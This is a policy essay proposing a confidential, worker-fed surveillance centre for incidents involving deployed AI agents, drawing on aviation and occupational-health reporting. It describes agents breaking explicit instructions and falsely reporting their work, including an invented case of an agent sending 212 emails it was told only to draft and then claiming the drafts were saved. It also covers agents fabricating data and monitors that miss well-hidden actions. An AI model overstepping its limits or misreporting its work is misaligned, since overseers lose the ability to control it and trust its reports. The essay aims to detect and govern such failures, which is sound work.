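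OpenAI says it has internal channels for raising safety concerns and takes every report seriously, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times investigation. In the same summary, however, the two employees say the company added no further safeguards after their warning. A channel that reaches the right executives is of limited use if they are also trying to meet the release date.

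### How pilots report their own mistakes

US aviation has a confidential system for reporting incidents, whether or not anyone did something wrong. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

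In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The system's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, says the designers wanted the system to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. NASA runs the ASRS because NASA has no power to punish pilots. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system.

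Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends to the wrong altitude. The process works like this:

1. The pilot sends NASA a report with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. An analyst can call the pilot to ask for more detail.
3. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report and keeps no record of the name.
4. NASA removes or blurs details such as the date and airline before adding the report to a public database.

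If the report reveals a hazard that other pilots might meet, NASA can also send an alert to the people able to fix it.

A pilot who reports a mistake gets two kinds of protection. Federal aviation rules stop the FAA from using the report itself to punish them. If the FAA learns about the mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation, but it won't normally fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This second protection applies only if the mistake wasn't deliberate, the pilot had no recorded violation in the previous five years, and they sent the report within ten days.

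Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to investigators with the names attached. A pilot whose mistake shows a lack of competence can't avoid a penalty by reporting it either.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical recent year, mostly from pilots. NASA encourages people to report events however minor they seem. But as with other reports that lack a denominator, we can't use them to calculate a rate. The total could rise because the FAA became better at catching mistakes, which would give more pilots a reason to seek the protection that comes with reporting.

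NASA's *Supporting Statement* describes a similar system that NASA now runs for railway workers, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System. The method can therefore work outside aviation, though railways resemble airlines more than AI companies do.

### Would the same approach work for AI?

Pilots fear that the FAA will suspend their licences, and the FAA can promise not to. A waiver of government penalties would do little for AI researchers, who have no licence to lose and whose employers are the most likely to punish them. An AI version of ASRS would also need strong protection from retaliation, and it would need to cover ordinary incidents as well as catastrophic risks.

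Removing names would also hide AI workers less well than it hides pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so a report without a name, date or airline could have come from almost any of them. But perhaps six people worked on a particular AI test, and the company may be able to see which of them opened the transcript. OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones before firing them.

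A surveillance centre could make reports harder to trace by asking every developer the same question. If an employee reports that an agent reached the internet during a supposedly offline test, the centre could ask all developers to search for similar cases. No company would know whether its own staff had prompted the question. This would work less well for an unusual failure that only one company could have had, and the centre might sometimes have to choose between warning others and protecting the person who reported it.

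Confidentiality is a problem for companies too. An aviation report about a wrong altitude seldom reveals anything valuable, but a report about an AI model might reveal how it works or how to break into the developer's systems. OpenAI could reasonably object to employees deciding for themselves which of its secrets to send outside.

The centre could keep the technical details private and publish only the lesson. "Check that your offline tests are really offline" would have been a useful warning before Anthropic discovered its four breaches, and it reveals no secrets. SB 53 already requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing reports on. The centre would still need very good security, since the Times investigation found that outsiders had been able to read OpenAI employees' internal messages. It would also need legal permission to receive reports, so that a non-disclosure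 agreement couldn't block them.

Finally, protection from penalties could let people escape responsibility. An engineer might carelessly give an agent access to the internet, report it the next day and face no consequences. A company might file a report to make it harder to sue.

The ASRS rules suggest how to limit this. The protection could cover an individual's honest mistake but not a deliberate act, a crime or an attempt to hide earlier harm. It need not cover the company, although GovAI's safe-harbour proposal would protect companies for what they disclose. Regulators and courts could still use logs and other evidence obtained elsewhere, just as the FAA can use radar. The careless engineer might avoid punishment, but the developer would learn about the open connection the next day instead of finding it in old transcripts months later.

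## A worker-fed reporting system for deployed AI, step by step

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, pesticides, rail and workplace safety. Wei and Heim are less sure that the aviation system would transfer to AI than the many people who propose copying it. NASA's aviation system has received more than two million reports, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined its railway version, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete with each other and already hesitate to share technical data, so they might not join either.

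Taking parts from several systems makes more sense than copying one. Nobody has tested a system built around reports from people who work with AI agents, so the design that follows is a proposal.

### Why some hazards came to light faster than others

Employers or the state acted quickly on the DBCP cases at Lathrop and the lead poisonings in Massachusetts, while popcorn and stone workers fell ill for years before a doctor raised the alarm.

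In both of the quick episodes, somebody saw several cases together and a medical test gave a clear answer. Each employer also faced a union or a state agency that it had to take seriously. In the slow episodes, the patients were scattered among doctors who often mistook the disease for a more common one. The popcorn workers then waited more than ten years for a federal rule that did not come.

A surveillance centre for AI incidents could try to reproduce the conditions of the quick cases. It would collect reports from many employers, use logs in place of medical tests, and send its findings to a regulator that is required to respond.

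### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. The table gives a choice for each and the experience that supports it.

| Dimension | Proposed choice | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, with penalties left to regulators | SENSOR keeps surveillance apart from compensation |
| Who reports, and to whom | Any worker, plus recruited sentinel reporters, to a centre that isn't a regulator | GAST accepts workers' reports, and NASA can't punish pilots |
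| Type of incident | One kind of safety incident at first | SENSOR's short list of diseases |
| Level of risk | Near misses as well as harm | Aviation |
| Enforcement | Voluntary for workers, but employers must hand over logs | Doctors ignored mandatory reporting, and NIOSH can copy employers' records |
| Anonymity | Confidential, so that the centre can call back | Aviation |
| After the report | A reply to the reporter, alerts, and a regulator with a deadline | THOR's feedback to doctors, and the delays over diacetyl |

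The policy goal limits most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to report to someone who can fine them. They add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad. A separate centre avoids both problems but has no power of its own, so it needs a regulator to respond to its findings.

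Most reports would describe near misses. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. If the hospital had collected only incidents that did major harm, it would have missed about 99% of these reports.

Worker reports can't replace reports from companies. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the paper, says each channel has limits when used alone. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

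The system proposed here would serve as the voluntary reporting channel. It would depend on mandatory reporting to cover most of what happens in developers' own tests, because office workers can't see them. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, and the surveillance centre could refer its most serious cases to such an agency.

### What to report

The first target event would be an agent at work exceeding its instructions and misreporting what it did. An event would need both parts to count, because agents often misreport their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had written about their own work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. In one case, an agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place.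 At that rate, if 10,000 workers each received 20 such reports a month, about 74,000 of the reports would contain a false or unsupported claim.

Even the combination of a broken instruction and a false report is common if trivial cases count. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In about 1,000 of them, or one for every 20 sessions or so, the agent had both broken an explicit instruction and misreported its work. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. The centre's workload therefore depends heavily on how serious an event must be to count.

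Workers shouldn't have to judge this themselves. As in SENSOR, they would get a loose reporting guideline, and the centre would apply a strict case definition. The guideline could be one sentence:

> Tell us if an AI agent did something at work that you hadn't asked for, or had told it not to do, and you found out from somewhere other than the agent.

The guideline should come with examples, such as an agent that sent a message, deleted files outside its task or switched off a security check. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to recall a time an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the study's 23 types. When shown short scenarios, participants together had experienced all 23. The difference was most striking for excessive flattery, which nobody had mentioned unprompted but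 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced.

People who don't use the agent, like the Philadelphia police, need a different sentence, such as "Tell us if you received a message, form or booking that you think an AI agent sent by mistake."

The centre would count an event as a case if it met four conditions:

1. An AI agent took the action.
2. Neither the people using the agent nor an attacker had directed it to.
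3. The action broke a limit that somebody had stated or that the task clearly implied, and it was significant. It reached someone outside the organisation, moved money, exposed or destroyed data, or weakened a security or monitoring control.
4. The agent's account of its work left the action out or described it falsely.

The first three conditions follow the definition of a control incident from NIST, NSA and CISA. If an attacker planted the instruction, for example in a web page that the agent read, the centre would pass the report to a cybersecurity agency. The fourth condition is an addition, and it doesn't require anyone to show that the agent meant to deceive.

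The third condition refers to limits rather than permissions. If the case definition excused everything an agent had technical permission to do, an employer could keep incidents from counting as cases by giving its agents more permissions. Wei and Heim describe a similar loophole in state laws that excused companies from reporting stolen data if the data were encrypted. Companies did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key.

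Each report would also get a grade for certainty, adapted from SENSOR-Pesticides, and a separate rating for severity.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Definite | Logs or other direct records support all four conditions |
| Probable | Independent evidence shows the action, and the reporter's account covers the rest |
| Possible | The reporter's account only |
| Suspicious | The event fits the pattern, but nobody can tell yet whether an AI agent was involved |

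### The form

Only the first question on the form would be compulsory.

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Event | What did the agent do, and how did you find out? |
| System and version | Which product was it, if you know? |
| Task | What was it supposed to be doing? |
| Instructions | What exactly did you tell it, and did it have standing rules? |
| Permissions | Which files, accounts and tools could it use? |
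| The agent's account | What did it report having done? |
| Logs | Who might have a record of what it did? |
| Similar events | Have any of your colleagues seen something like this? |

The sample form in Sidhu and colleagues has more fields, including ones for the AI model's type and architecture, which few office workers could fill in. NIOSH's Health Hazard Evaluations start with a worker's concern, and investigators find the rest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly suggests requesting more documents for more severe incidents.

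The question about colleagues comes from SENSOR's guideline for carpal tunnel syndrome. Cybersecurity officials have a similar interest. Pogorelec reported in November, in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), that the US agency changed its form partly to connect separate attacks.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the organisations using their agents keep three kinds of record for investigators: activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. The worker would only need to say who might hold these records.

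### Who does the doctor's job?

When a worker reports that an agent "did something odd", somebody has to rule out innocent explanations, such as a colleague changing the file. In occupational medicine, doctors do much of this checking before they report a case.

The nearest substitute may be the IT contractor who looks after computers for many small businesses. Contractors can often reach the logs, and they may see the same product at dozens of clients, much as a chest physician sees patients from several factories. The centre could recruit them as sentinel reporters, along with support staff at larger employers. It could start in software and finance, where agents are common or mistakes are costly, and add union safety representatives at workplaces that have them.

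These reporters would need training. Most of the physicians in Rutstein's example missed a clear case of asbestosis, and there is no evidence that IT staff would be better at recognising misaligned behaviour. The centre could test them on logs from known cases before relying on their reports. It should also ask them to report events that seem minor. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice but less serious than did people who had only read about it, so experienced reporters may notice more events but also dismiss more of them.

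A contractor who recommended the agent also has a reason to blame the user. Workers should therefore be able to report directly, as they can to GAST, and engineers at the centre should make the final judgement. The contractor would gather evidence and rule out obvious mistakes.

### An invented report from start to finish

On Monday, an accounts clerk at a builders' merchant asks an AI agent to draft payment reminders to 212 customers and leave them for her to approve. The agent reports that the drafts are ready. On Tuesday, a customer rings to complain about a reminder, and the clerk finds no drafts, so she fills in the reporting form.

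**Triage.** A duty officer reads the report that afternoon and calls her to check whether the agent is still running. The officer advises the firm to remove the agent's permission to send email. The report starts as "possible" and becomes "probable" when the customer forwards the reminder.

**The log.** On Wednesday the firm's IT contractor finds the log record. The tool for saving drafts had failed, so the agent used the tool for sending email instead, then reported that it had saved 212 drafts. The clerk had told the agent not to send anything, and the contractor finds no hidden instructions in the customer files. The case is now "definite", with moderate severity because the emails reached outsiders but nobody lost money.

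**The panel.** An engineer, an investigator and an accountant meet the following week. The engineer has repeated the task on a copy of the system, using fake addresses. The agent sent no emails in 50 runs when the draft tool worked, but it sent them in 9 of 50 runs when the tool failed.

**Similar reports.** McGregor and colleagues define a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one. The centre searches more broadly than this, because products with different names may share a model. It finds two "possible" reports, from a letting agency and a vet, about other products built on the same model. It also checks public collections such as the one described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which holds 487 records of events involving agents. The panel judges the three reports one by one, because three are too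 few for RNV3P's ratios to be reliable.

**The response.** The clerk learns what the panel found. The centre notifies the software firms and publishes a short warning that an agent asked only to draft emails shouldn't have permission to send them. It also sends the developer an extract from the log and asks the developer to search its own records within 14 days. The developer must report both how many tasks it searched and how many cases it found, so that the centre can calculate a rate.

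**The regulator.** If the developer doesn't answer, or the agent still sends emails after a fix, the centre sends its finding to a regulator. The regulator then has 30 days to publish what it will do and why. A severe case goes to the regulator at once.

The popcorn case supports a deadline for the regulator's response, since OSHA took 14 months to refuse the unions' petition. AI law often has no such deadline. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act explicitly tells authorities to act on serious incidents only when they involve a high-risk system. For general-purpose models, the Act leaves the response to the European Commission's discretion. A deadline wouldn't force a regulator to act, but a published refusal would give workers and legislators something to challenge.

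The centre may not know which regulator should respond to a report. Matias and Zhang note that New York's new law creates an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. But that law covers only the largest models, so a report about an email sent by a small firm's AI agent might fall to a privacy or consumer regulator instead. The centre would therefore need agreements with several regulators.

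### How much work would this be?

Suppose 10,000 people have agreed to report. Each month they see ten true events between them, report 20% of those, and also send 50 mistaken reports. The centre receives 52 reports, of which two are true.

Ten events a month is an assumption. For comparison, at the rate Tang and colleagues found, 10,000 people who each started two sessions a month would together encounter about 11 hard-to-reverse episodes a month. Heavy users would encounter many more, but not all episodes would fit the case definition.

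Better guidance might double the share of true events that people report and halve the number of mistakes. The centre could also use software to check each report against the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that compares an agent's claims with the record of its work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the sound ones.

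| | True reports left | Mistaken reports left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Better guidance | 4 | 25 | 14% |
| Log check | 1.7 | 1.1 | 61% |
| Both | 3.5 | 0.6 | 86% |

In the researchers' test, 91% of the detector's alarms were correct. Here the figure is 61% because unfaithful cases are rarer. About a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful, compared with 4% of the reports reaching the centre.

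The real benefit would probably be smaller. Workers report events that already look suspicious, and the detector may make more errors on the agent's accounts of them than on ordinary claims. It also checks only whether the agent's account was false, so a person would still have to decide whether the agent exceeded its limits.

Access to logs matters even more than the accuracy of the detector. If the centre could get logs for only half the reports, about 27 would be left for people to investigate, and only 7% of those would be true.

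If each investigation takes a day, the basic system needs 52 working days a month, or two to three full-time staff. If each report first gets a half-hour log check and only those that pass get a full day's investigation, the total falls to about six days a month. With a million reporters, the centre would need roughly 250 investigators without log checks and 30 with them.

The log check delays the first report only slightly. When people report one event in five, the first report arrives after five events on average, or about two weeks at this rate. The check rejects 13% of true reports, which raises the average to almost six events. The centre should still keep the rejected reports, because several similar ones might justify a second look.

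### Where the comparison with occupational disease breaks down

A developer can replace a model within weeks, whereas a factory's dust changes little from month to month. NIOSH surveyed the popcorn plant about three months after the state asked for help. After a similar delay, an AI product might be running on a different model. The centre would therefore need developers to keep old versions available for testing, and it should group reports by behaviour as well as by version. Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026 agents gave developers less cause to object overall, but cases where agents broke instructions or gave false accounts made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. This suggests that the target event can persist after a model is replaced.

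A fault in a widely used model can also appear everywhere on the same day. Suppose an update causes 300 events among the 10,000 reporters in one morning. If they report 20% of them, the centre gets 60 reports that morning, more than it normally gets in a month. The centre would easily notice the problem, but it would need to recognise quickly that the reports describe a single fault, so that the developer could withdraw the update.

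Logs can show which tool an agent used and when, which is more exact than what most patients can report about an exposure. But Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of 27% of episodes from the conversation records, and for false accounts the figure was 48%. Fuller logs would help, but Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents that privacy settings can limit the data available to investigators, and that investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect.

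The hardest problem is that workers may see nothing when an agent hides its actions well. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, users tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated getting round security controls as the most serious type, and only five of the 17 people asked about it said they had experienced it. The study recorded users' impressions and didn't test what they could detect, but its results suggest that worker reports would over-represent failures that are easy to notice.

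*Scheming in the wild*, which searched users' public posts, has the same limitation. It describes an agent that repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard and made up data to support the claim. The paper found no real-world examples of models deliberately underperforming in tests, which might mean that models don't do this outside experiments or that users can't see it.

The centre would therefore also have to examine logs from workplaces where nobody had complained, as Queensland tested stone workers who felt well.

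### Could automated monitoring do the job instead?

Software may catch an agent's misreports more easily than people can. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) explains that researchers can check an agent's claims against the record of the tools it used. Anthropic already measures false claims of completion in its models. If every agent came with a good detector, the clerk might have been warned on Monday, before any customer called.

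But a detector can check only the records it receives, and a small firm running an open model on its own computers may have no monitoring at all. Software may also miss breaches of unwritten limits that the clerk would recognise immediately, such as the agent contacting a customer whose husband has just died.

False alarms are a problem for monitoring too. A company whose agents made a million valid claims a month would get about 22,000 false alarms at the error rate of Yang and colleagues' detector. Tang and colleagues had a language model search for episodes and then check its own findings, and it confirmed only 54% of them.

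Worker reports and automated monitoring would work better together. A worker's report can show what to look for, and an automated search can then find other cases. Monitoring would also supply the number of tasks, which workers can't know. Dixon and Frase recommend exploring automated data collection alongside the three reporting channels they propose.

Running monitors and worker reporting in the same workplaces would also show how much each misses. If a monitor finds 40 events, workers report 10, and five events appear in both sets, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of 80. The true total would probably be higher, because both are likely to miss a well-hidden action. If monitors found nearly everything that workers reported, the centre could reasonably move money from recruiting reporters to log audits.

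### Machine-written reports

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents themselves could collect information about incidents and file reports. It also warns that a reporting system needs to filter out large numbers of spurious reports. A faulty agent might report the same event 5,000 times, and a company could use an agent to file false complaints about a competitor.

The centre could put reports from agents in a separate queue and count events instead of reports, as New York's lead registry counted people instead of blood tests. Recruited reporters could each have an account with a daily limit on reports. An open form is harder to protect, but the centre could ask for a detail it can check, such as the time of an email.

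The system shouldn't reject a report just because a chatbot helped write it. Many workers would find reports easier to write that way, especially in a second language. But a chatbot may add a plausible cause that the worker never mentioned, so the form should also ask for the worker's own notes.

### Privacy and employers

The log in the invented case contains the names and debts of 212 customers. It would also show everything the clerk typed, including any mistakes she made. In a hospital, such a log might contain medical records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) consulted 23 experts about reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, and privacy is among the challenges it raises.

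The worker should therefore send a description of the incident rather than the log. The centre could ask the employer for the relevant hour of records with the names removed, or run the detector on the employer's computers and collect only the result. The law would also have to stop employers from using the log to punish the worker for reporting.

Employers may resist for the same reasons they under-record injuries, and because they fear lawsuits. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. The same protection could cover an employer's report to the centre, while leaving the original logs available as evidence.

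On the other hand, the employer is often a victim of a faulty agent. Unlike the popcorn company, which controlled the ventilation in its own plant, the builders' merchant didn't design the agent and may welcome help in dealing with the developer. Small firms in particular have little chance of getting an answer from a large AI company on their own. A centre that offered free investigations, as NIOSH does, would give them a reason to cooperate.

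Some employers would still refuse to hand over logs, particularly those that had ignored warnings or given an agent far too much access. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that AI companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. A voluntary system would leave employers with the same choice, and the railway system shows how few companies may join if they don't have to. The centre would therefore need a legal right to obtain logs, like NIOSH's right to copy employers' records. Without it, the centre could still collect workers' accounts and warn other users, but many of its cases would remain classified as "possible".
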